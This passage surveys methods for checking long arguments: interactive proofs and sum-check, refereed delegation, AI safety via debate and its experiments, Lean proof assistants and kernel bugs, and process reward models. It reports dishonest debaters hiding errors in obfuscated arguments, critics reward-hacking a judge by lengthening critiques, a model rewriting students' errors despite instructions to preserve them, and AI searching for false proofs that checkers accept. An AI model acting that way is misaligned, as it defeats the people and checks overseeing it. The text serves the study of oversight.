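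The protocol fails if the prover can predict the random numbers. If it knew that the first would be 3, it could send 8X³ + 22X + 42. Modulo 101, the values at 0 and 1 add up to 13, and the value at 3 is the correct 21. From then on the prover could answer every question honestly, and the verifier would accept the false sum.

With eight inputs, the verifier could more easily have done the sum itself. With 40 variables, the prover has to sum over about a trillion inputs, but the conversation takes only 40 rounds and the verifier still computes just one value of the polynomial.

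The protocol can also show that a sudoku grid has no solution, a claim with no known short written proof in general. A prover can turn the rules into a polynomial that equals 1 for each valid filling of the grid and 0 for every other filling. Its values over all fillings add up to the number of solutions, so the prover can use sum-check to convince the verifier that this number is zero, as long as the prime is larger than any possible count.

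### Provers with limited time

No real prover has unlimited computing power, though the assumption is convenient. In Shamir's protocol, according to MIT, the prover's running time can be exponential in the time the original computation takes, which would rule out most uses.

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first published in 2008) presents interactive proofs in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time. Researchers call such proofs doubly efficient. The computation must be written as a circuit, a network of simple operations arranged in layers. The prover starts with a claim about the output, and a run of sum-check turns it into a claim about the layer below. This repeats until the claim is about the input, which the verifier already has.

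The number of rounds grows with the number of layers, and only slowly with the total number of operations. Adding up a million numbers in pairs takes 20 layers, so the verifier saves a lot of work. If each operation depends on the result of the one before, there are as many layers as operations, and the method saves nothing.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A verifier with two provers who disagree can use a much simpler method. Suppose an accountant independently works out the balances for the bank statement from the previous section, which has one wrong addition at line 600 of 1,000. The bank and the accountant agree on the opening balance but disagree on the closing one, so the customer asks both for the balance at line 500. They agree, so their disagreement must start after that line. They disagree at line 750, so the customer tries line 625, and so on. After ten questions, the customer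 knows that they agree at line 599 and disagree at line 600, and has only one addition to check.

Each question halves the range, so 20 questions are enough for a computation of about a million steps. Lying about the intermediate results doesn't help the dishonest party, because the search always ends at a step where both parties accept the state before it and dispute the state after it. The verifier can carry out that step to see who is right.

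*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) developed this idea for a client that hires several untrusted servers. The client gets the correct answer if at least one server is honest. The servers can send short fingerprints of their intermediate states, so the client doesn't have to compare their full memories.

Small steps add a lot of time for someone who reads a whole argument, but almost none here. The intermediate reader in the earlier model would need about 97 days without a break to check a million inferences, even at the best step size. If that reader takes 8 seconds to compare two answers, 20 comparisons and a check of a single inference take less than three minutes. Cutting every step into a thousand smaller ones would add only about ten comparisons, and the last step would be far easier to judge. False alarms don't add up, because the reader judges only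 one step.

*Verde* (2025), by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, describes how a referee can settle a dispute between two companies over the result of training a neural network. The referee first finds the training step where their results diverge, then the single operation within that step where they diverge, such as a matrix multiplication. Recomputing that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The main difficulty is that two honest companies may get different results, because computers round off decimals and different chips add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that keeps the order the same across chips, which made a small Llama model run about 60% slower. They put the total overhead at less than tenfold, compared with at least 10,000-fold for a cryptographic proof. If both companies cheat, however, the referee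 exposes only one of them and accepts the other's wrong result.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) extends the approach to judging models whose inner workings the verifier can't see. A weak verifier with two competing provers, one of them honest, can judge such models far more accurately than it could with similar resources and one prover or none.

### From computation to debate

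Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems debate when a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. The systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

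*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first system traces through the function to defend it. The second system objects to one step in the trace, where the code calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The person only has to check which version is installed.

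Debate uses a second system because sum-check can't handle human judgement. Sum-check needs the polynomial's value at inputs such as x = 3, but a person can answer only the real questions, which correspond to 0s and 1s. Irving and his co-authors proved that debate also covers PSPACE, and Chen and colleagues point out that this result, unlike Shamir's, still holds when the computation consults a black box such as a person. However, debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which has an incentive to be truthful. It depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which may not be true of every subject.

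Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every operation in a computation, and the other points to one that is wrong. For a circuit with s operations, the judge needs at most

log₂ s + 3

bits: the location of the disputed operation, its two inputs and its output. That makes 23 bits for a million operations. The theorem assumes debaters of unlimited power, though, and counts bits instead of minutes. When the disputed step is a matter of opinion, a single bit may take a person all afternoon.

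In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In their protocols, the side with the right answer needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. For example, a person could help train a model that writes contracts by reading a fixed number of sentences from each contract, whatever its length.

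But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that this version can be too long for an AI to produce, even when a version that another AI could follow is short. A *recursive* debate avoids writing it all out. One debater splits the claim into a few smaller claims, the other chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

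### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano tried out debate with people as both debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules but found one they couldn't fix (*Debate update*, 2020). A dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Each step looked plausible, and the honest debater could not say which one was wrong, even when it was clear that one had to be.

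A calculation can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves 4, so 15 is not prime. More refined tests of this kind work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, even when their factors are infeasible to find.

Suppose a dishonest debater takes the product of two huge primes and claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent can prove that the number has a factor by running a quick primality test, but doesn't know which range to dispute. If the opponent picks a range that contains no factor, the dishonest debater can defend a true claim and win.

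In a recursive debate, the dishonest side chooses how to split up the argument, and may split it into pieces that neither side can evaluate. This problem never arises for the accountant in the banking example, who has worked out every balance and can say which one is wrong.

Changing who wins by default doesn't solve the problem. Obfuscated arguments succeed if the author wins whenever the opponent can't locate an error, but if the opponent can win by claiming an error exists without locating it, they can defeat every argument, including correct ones.

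### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead let the opponent express uncertainty. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and labels the estimator's probability too high or too low. It gains if the label is right and loses if it is wrong. The process repeats on the chosen subclaim until a person judges the last one.

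Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. In the last round, a prover who says that this is too low gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average it gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover also gains zero on average by saying that 90% is too high. An honest prover who knew that all ten subclaims were true would gain 0.1 every time. The prover therefore gains on average only if it knows something the estimator doesn't, so an error that nobody can find doesn't help it.

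The researchers prove that a suitable estimator can limit any dishonest prover to a small average gain. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split each claim into only a few subclaims.

Honest provers face a harder requirement, because an estimator can attack a correct argument by slightly lowering the probability of every subclaim. The conclusion must therefore not be too sensitive to small changes in those probabilities. The researchers call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being misjudged. They require this at every level of the debate.

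Their example is the claim that most published studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong but the claim is certain to fail, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. A proof with ten essential steps fails if any one of them is wrong. If the wrong step is chosen at random, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10, and it rises with the number of steps.

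The protocol takes much less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is far smaller than the number of subclaims in each split. Like the single-prover method of Chen and colleagues, it is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence than to mathematical proofs. The protocol rejects even a correct argument if there is no stable way to split it. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so fragile arguments lead to false alarms rather than missed errors.

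The paper's history shows how hard such arguments are to check. An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

### Experiments with model judges

In many early experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the benefit came from debaters passing on evidence from the passage. Someone checking a machine-written argument usually has the whole text, and debate had shown smaller and less consistent benefits in that situation.

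Elasky and his co-authors therefore let the judge see everything. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the first model also defended its solution without a critic. The table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

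| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings with large gains, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails. This fits the OSVerify results, where a model was much better at judging a proposed error than at judging a whole solution.

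The other two pairings gained nothing. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and took its opinion on trust. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether a critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge verifies what it says, before using it.

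Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from one independent critique, which takes less work than a full debate. But these debates were short and the judge could see the whole solution, so they don't test whether recursive debate can handle an argument too long to read.

### Experiments with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology. One was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each person chose one of two answers, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

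Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. When a single adviser argued for one of the answers instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Debate evidently corrected some misconceptions, but the judges ended up only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. They had also started about ten points below the people who heard a single adviser, so they had more room to improve.

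The team also asked some people about a related question that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result is no real evidence that the correction carries over. With a weighted vote of several people's answers, accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges started with much higher accuracy and gave mixed results. In one setting, reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after it read the debate, but the drop was not statistically significant. When similar judges discussed a case together, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern.

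A critic can also win by exploiting the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model. Critics with no word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left critics too little room to explain some of the subtler errors.

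## Proof assistants: handing small steps to a program

A program that applies fixed rules of inference can check millions of tiny steps without becoming less accurate, and a long critique can't change its result. Hardly anyone would want to write a proof in steps that small, so a proof assistant lets the author write larger steps and expands them into elementary inferences. A small trusted program, the kernel, then checks every inference. The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq).

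### How one word becomes seven inferences

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, compares writing a proof in it to playing a board game. The user sees the current goal and the available assumptions, and makes moves called tactics. Each tactic either proves the goal or replaces it with simpler ones.

Suppose the goal is (x + 1)(x + 1) = x·x + 2x + 1, where x is a whole number. The author can type `ring`, the name of a tactic for algebra, and the goal disappears. Behind that word, the tactic has to build a derivation. `ring` organises its work differently, by putting both sides into a standard form, but in basic rules of arithmetic a derivation could look like this:

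| Expression | Rule that gives it |
|---|---|
| (x + 1)(x + 1) | starting point |
| x(x + 1) + 1(x + 1) | distributivity |
| (x·x + x·1) + 1(x + 1) | distributivity |
| (x·x + x) + 1(x + 1) | a·1 = a |
| (x·x + x) + (x + 1) | 1·a = a |
| ((x·x + x) + x) + 1 | associativity |
| (x·x + (x + x)) + 1 | associativity |
| (x·x + 2x) + 1 | a + a = 2a |

The kernel works in even smaller steps. For the first use of distributivity, (a + b)c = ac + bc, it checks that x, 1 and x + 1 are the right kind of object to substitute for a, b and c, and that the result is the equation in the derivation. Most of the other lines change only part of the expression, so they also need a rule for replacing one part of an expression with something equal to it.

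The kernel doesn't rely on the tactic being right. If a bug in `ring` produced a derivation of (x + 1)(x + 1) = x·x + 1, at least one line would break a rule and the kernel would reject it. An author can therefore use a tactic by a stranger, or a proof by a language model, without trusting either. Soundness depends on the kernel. The tactics largely determine completeness, because if a tactic can't find a derivation of a true claim, the step fails and the author has to write smaller ones.

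A kernel that applies its rules correctly accepts every valid inference if it has enough time and memory, so false alarms don't accumulate over the steps of an existing derivation.

### The de Bruijn criterion

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, an early language for computer-checked proofs, in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small, independent program can check the proofs it produces. A sceptic can then inspect that program, or write another, without trusting the rest of the system. Lean can export its proofs so that independent kernels, such as Chris Bailey's nanoda, can check them.

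In July 2026 a false proof got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns what happens when you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check certain expressions inside definitions of data types. Kumar's version of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let through the expression Lean's kernel had skipped. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report, and nanoda already had a fix for its own bug.

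De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users need to keep both programs up to date. A cybersecurity model from OpenAI later helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda caught. This is good evidence that a second kernel adds protection, though it adds less against an AI that deliberately searches for false proofs that both programs accept.

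### The de Bruijn factor

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formalised proof divided by the length of the informal original. Freek Wiedijk compared compressed files, so that long names would not inflate the result, and found a factor of about 4 for textbook mathematics.

The figure depends heavily on how much of the required mathematics has already been formalized. In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard describes a 12-page machine-written argument that became 1,076 lines of Lean, or about 90 lines per page. The Lean version could use mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write.

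Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem required far more material that mathlib didn't contain. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The original proof is 129 pages long, so the Lean proof has about 100,000 lines for each original page. This ratio overstates the de Bruijn factor, because those 129 pages cite a large literature that Claude also had to formalise. If the relevant literature came to 3,000 pages, the figure would be about 4,300 lines per page, still nearly fifty times as many as in Buzzard's example. Anthropic says about 2.5 million of the lines are software-generated boilerplate.

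Langley (2026) recalls in *We have proof automation now* that the team behind seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. They spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program. This much work kept formal proof a specialist activity while people had to write it.

The extra length adds computation but little reading time, because a program checks the proof. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), he reports that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib.

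### Commands and stated facts

A person who does want to read a formal proof will find some styles much easier than others. Suppose that x lies between 1 and 2, and that the goal is √((x − 1)²) + |x − 2| = 1. A Lean author who has already shown h₁, that x − 1 is not negative, and h₂, that x − 2 is negative, could finish with two commands:

```
rw [Real.sqrt_sq h₁, abs_of_neg h₂]
ring
```

The first line is a command to rewrite the square root and the absolute value. It doesn't show the result, x − 1 + −(x − 2) = 1. A reader has to work that out or run Lean, which displays the goal after each command. In a script of several hundred commands, working out each goal by hand soon becomes impractical.

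A *declarative* proof states the intermediate facts instead. Mizar authors have written this way since the 1970s, and Isabelle has a language for it called Isar. In simplified form, an Isar proof of the same claim has three steps:

1. Have √((x − 1)²) = x − 1, using 1 < x.
2. Have |x − 2| = 2 − x, using x < 2.
3. Show the goal, using steps 1 and 2.

Someone who has never used Isabelle can follow this on paper. The software still has to find the small inferences behind each step, but the reader knows what it is trying to prove. If step 2 fails, the reader can also see which claim the software could not prove. Lean authors can write declaratively too, by stating facts with the keyword `have`, so the readability of a Lean proof depends on its author as well as on the language.

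### Certificates that spare the checker a search

A prover can also save the verifier work by recording how it found each step. Programs called SAT solvers do this when they report that a problem has no solution. A SAT problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can each be true or false. These four clauses have no solution:

1. a or b
2. not-a or b
3. a or not-b
4. not-a or not-b

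To prove this, a solver can derive two more clauses. Clause 5 is "b". Checking it starts by assuming b is false. Clause 1 then requires a to be true, which violates clause 2, so b must be true. Clause 6 is the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Checking it starts from clause 5, which makes b true. Clause 3 then requires a to be true, which violates clause 4.

DRAT, a standard format for these certificates, lists the new clauses and the old ones the checker can delete. It doesn't record which clauses justify each new one, so the checker has to search for them, sometimes among millions. LRAT adds references to the justifying clauses.

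| New clause | In DRAT | In LRAT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | b | b, using 1 and 2 |
| 6 | empty | empty, using 5, 3 and 4 |

Both formats also allow certain clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones but can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. An untrusted program can do the search once and add the references. If it makes a mistake, the final checker rejects the certificate. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Marijn Heule and colleagues introduced LRAT in 2017, along with checkers simple enough to prove correct in the proof assistants Coq and ACL2.

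The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows how large certificates can get. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem asks whether every way of colouring the whole numbers red and blue gives all three members of some triple the same colour. In 2016 Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that a colouring can avoid this for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

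The certificate for the possible case is a list of 7,824 colours that fits in less than a kilobyte. For the impossible case, the researchers used 800 processor cores for about two days and produced a DRAT proof of nearly 200 terabytes, which Alonso (2026) lists in *Weekly reads* as the "200 TB proof". They also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the full proof.

Checking the proof took thousands of processor hours. Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp then confirmed the result with a checker they had proved correct in Coq. Like LRAT, their format records which clauses were used to derive each new one. An ordinary C program that used the format ran about a hundred times as fast as a leading checker that had to search for those clauses.

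Kernels can be too slow to process a large certificate. Lean can instead run a checking program as compiled code and accept the answer as an axiom, a claim that needs no proof. The reader then has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reported finding a piece of text that Lean's ordinary evaluator treated as empty and the compiled code treated as non-empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the company could use this mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. Readers can protect themselves from similar bugs by asking Lean to list the axioms behind a proof, which shows whether the proof relies on compiled code in this way.

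### Checking a thousand lines in five minutes

The 12-page argument that Buzzard received in July 2026 answered a 60-year-old question about group schemes, the analogues of groups in algebraic geometry. In an ordinary group with four members, combining four copies of any member gives the identity. Alexander Grothendieck had asked whether the corresponding rule holds for every group scheme, and OpenAI's model Sol found one of order 4 for which it fails.

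Buzzard replied that he didn't read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. It arrived four hours later, the work of Anthropic's model Fable. He scanned the 1,076 lines for anything that might damage his computer, since Lean is also a programming language and can delete files. He then checked three things, which took less than five minutes in total:

- The theorem's statement used only concepts from mathlib, so he could trust that they had their usual meanings.
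- The statement was that a counterexample exists.
- The proof compiled.

After that he knew that the counterexample was correct, though he had not followed the argument for it. Langley argues more generally that once a statement is right, its proof only has to exist, and its contents don't matter. He allows two exceptions: people may have to adapt a proof when the software it describes changes, and a badly built proof can use up the checker's memory.

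Buzzard's five minutes depended on a short statement made up of familiar concepts. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) describes much harder cases. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, in Lean takes over 10,000 lines of new definitions. The AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of the finite simple groups, the theorem whose proof Babai and colleagues had in mind when they designed transparent proofs. To be sure that Axiom proved the right theorem, someone would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions in a machine-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have done so.

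### When the statement is wrong

A formal statement can look right and still be wrong, as in Buzzard's example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any proof of it.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because the proof compiles. Suppose an author formalises the claim about 51 numbers but writes "let S contain 51 different whole numbers from 1 to 50". No such S exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about S. Lean's kernel can't detect the mistake, because every inference is valid.

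Buzzard considers Axiom's proof of the classification to be by far the best evidence that its definitions are right. A random mistake in one of them would probably make such an intricate theorem false, and then no proof would compile. This reasoning is much weaker if a mistake makes a theorem easier to prove, or if the prover chose the definitions to get a proof accepted.

Lean code can also prove a different theorem from the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Buzzard found that around 38 of 290 such theorems had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed that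 the code proved the paper's main result.

Buzzard recommends that readers check whether the Lean statement matches the paper, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel accepts it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files using these checks. Six kernels accepted every file, but the newest version of Lean could no longer compile two of them. Thirteen statements on the site overstated what the files proved, so in this small sample the prose was much less reliable than the proofs.

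### How mathematicians accept new results

Mathematicians have begun to treat the existence of a Lean proof as a reason to accept a result before they understand it. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, and Aaronson reported that both came with Lean versions. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent of a matrix can't be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications. By the end of the month, Fortnow had called it the most important complexity result of the year, at least for now.

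OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, released the same week, also passed Lean's check. The conjecture was that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls it one of the two big open problems in optimisation. In both cases, people still have to confirm that the formal definitions of a circuit, a permanent or a path match the intended meanings. They can do that without following the argument, and specialists can spend longer studying the ideas.

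People can also trust two proofs of the same theorem differently when only one has been checked in Lean. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that every smooth four-dimensional shape of a certain kind is equivalent to the standard sphere. Only one of its two proofs had a Lean version. The other used tools that Kim Morrison had helped invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that without a Lean proof this argument might be "nonsense", and invited people to use their AIs to formalise it.

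### Proofs that nobody reads

A mathematician can learn from Buzzard's method that a theorem is true, but not why. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis argues that the real product of mathematics is understanding. He mocks a profession in which definitions earn no credit and the best jobs go to people who prove the hardest theorems. In his view, even a correct formal proof has little value if nobody can learn from it.

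Lean users had complained about machine-written code well before the proofs reached millions of lines. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) includes a discussion of Gauss, an AI system for formalising mathematics, and its work on the prime number theorem. Matthew Ballard remarked on the "monster proof bodies" and asked how much memory the agents could save by stating more of their intermediate results in general form. Similar complaints followed in 2026, after Gauss finished formalising Maryna Viazovska's work on how densely spheres can be packed in eight dimensions.

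Buzzard partly agrees. He has called some machine-written Lean horrible and some decent. He was already 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was correct, and he thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about it from the formal proof. He is continuing his own project to formalise a more modern proof because he has promised to add basic objects of number theory to mathlib and to produce a document in which people can explore the argument.

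The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If the statement is clear and the program can handle the proof's size, an unreadable proof takes a person almost no extra effort to check, but it is much harder to learn from, reuse or repair. The definitions do need to be readable, because people have to read them even if they only want to know whether the theorem is true.

### Checking ordinary prose one step at a time

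Most arguments are still written in prose, and someone has to translate them before a kernel can check them. The translation often exposes mistakes. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, formalised the main results of a number theory paper without help from language models and found many errors and omissions in the informal proof. The finished version addresses all of them.

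Language models can make the translation much faster. In *StepProof*, Hu, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) had a model translate a proof into Isabelle one sentence at a time. Isabelle checks each sentence before the model moves on, so a failure affects only one step and the user can see where. The researchers compared this with translating the whole proof at once, using the small model Llama 3 8B and correct solutions to school mathematics problems.

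With one attempt, the stepwise method verified 6.1% of the solutions and the whole-proof method 5.3%. On a test set of 1,319 problems, that difference is about ten problems and could be chance. The gain in speed was clearer, with the average time Isabelle needed for a successful proof falling from 215 seconds to 130. With up to ten attempts, the stepwise method verified 27.9% of the solutions. Since the solutions were correct, the other 72% were false alarms. A stronger model would probably produce far fewer false alarms.

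Some of the failures came from the way people write. No program can verify "Make sure you see why this is the case", and one solution used the fact that 7 has an inverse modulo 50 before explaining why. Hu and colleagues removed such sentences and reordered steps in 100 number theory solutions, which raised the number that passed completely from 6 to 12. The difference is only six solutions, but it suggests that the way an argument is written also affects how much work formal checking takes.

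*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of a model's reasoning into Lean and sorts the results into four groups: steps that need no check, steps it can't translate, steps it translates and proves, and steps it translates but can't prove. A step in the last group may be wrong, but the translation may also be wrong or the prover too weak. *Safe* therefore trains a small model to turn the whole sequence of results into a score, which it combines with the score from a process reward model. The combined score makes use of uncertain results, but it doesn't carry the guarantee that Lean's kernel gives for a proved step.

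### LeanSide and its students

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested step-by-step formalisation with students who could not write Lean. LeanSide takes a typed or handwritten proof, translates each assertion into a Lean statement and only then tries to prove it. Keeping these jobs separate makes it harder for the system to change a claim into one it can prove. It then translates the Lean statement back into English so the student can check whether it matches what they meant.

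The researchers observed 23 sessions in which students on a linear algebra course wrote 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 of them fully correct. LeanSide wrongly reported an error in 11 of these and called another four incomplete, so it raised a false alarm on 27% of correct proofs. It raised a false alarm on only 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. With about 8.5 steps per proof, that rate would affect 29% of correct proofs if false alarms were independent. LeanSide wrongly reported an error in 20%, perhaps because false alarms tended to occur in the same proofs.

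The kernel could not prevent every missed error either. LeanSide accepted one wrong step because it had classified the step as a fact the student was repeating, and it doesn't check such facts. It also changed the meaning of 22 of the 117 incorrect steps when translating them into Lean, compared with 18 of the 1,038 correct ones. The most common cause was a small slip, such as a missing matrix transpose, that prevented the Lean statement from compiling. The model then corrected the slip while trying to make the statement compile, although its instructions were to preserve mistakes. Students noticed most of these changes, and their judgements matched the experts' on 83% of the steps whose meaning had changed.

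Lean's error messages were often too detailed for the students. When LeanSide rejected a step, its message explained the actual mistake 63% of the time. Many of the other messages described a failure in a small inference that the student had never thought of as a separate step. Hints about what to do next worked better because LeanSide based them on a list of steps that suited the course. The experts thought 11 of 13 hints made sense. LeanSide also used the list to warn students when a valid step covered too much at once. Despite the false alarms and obscure messages, more than half of the students' 87 revisions after feedback improved their proofs.

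### How much AI helps people formalise proofs

In the summer of 2025, Collins, Frieder and colleagues measured the work of translating informal proofs into Lean (*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, 2026). Seven people each tried to formalise six proofs, three in a week when they could use any AI tools and three in a week when they could use none. Experienced Lean users graded the attempts, counting one as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

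Access to AI raised the probability of a correct formalisation by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. Nobody solved the hardest problem, even with AI. Most participants wrote much of the Lean themselves and used AI to complete lines or find theorems in the library. The participant who left most of the work to AI had little experience with Lean or mathematics and solved one of the six problems.

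The study did not show whether AI saved time. The estimated effect was about 7 extra minutes per problem, but the confidence interval ran from 44 minutes saved to 57 minutes lost. The participants also worked before coding agents became popular. A year later, Fable needed only four hours to formalise the counterexample to Grothendieck's question.

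## Process reward models: where one step ends and the next begins

Before a process reward model can score the steps of a reasoning trace, somebody has to decide where each step ends. In Lean, the formal language defines what counts as an inference, so the boundaries are already fixed. Ordinary prose has no such boundaries, and dividing the same text differently can change the scores.

### How the scoring works

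*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer cuts a solution into steps and inserts a special marker after each one. At every marker, the reward model outputs a score between 0 and 1 based only on the problem and the steps so far, so it can also score a solution that another model is still writing.

To train the scorer, the developer needs a label y for each step, 1 for good and 0 for bad. If the model gives the step a score of r, a common measure of its error is

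−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r).

For a good step, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total error and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training reduces the total, so the model learns above all to avoid confident mistakes.

Some scorers produce only a number. Others first write a critique of the step and then answer "yes" or "no", and the score is the probability of "yes" compared with "no". *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls these scorers generative. Writing the critique takes more computation, but a reader can use it to see what is wrong with the step.

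Developers use the scores to pick the best of several finished solutions, or to drop weak partial solutions during a search. They also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write whatever scores well.

### Labels from people

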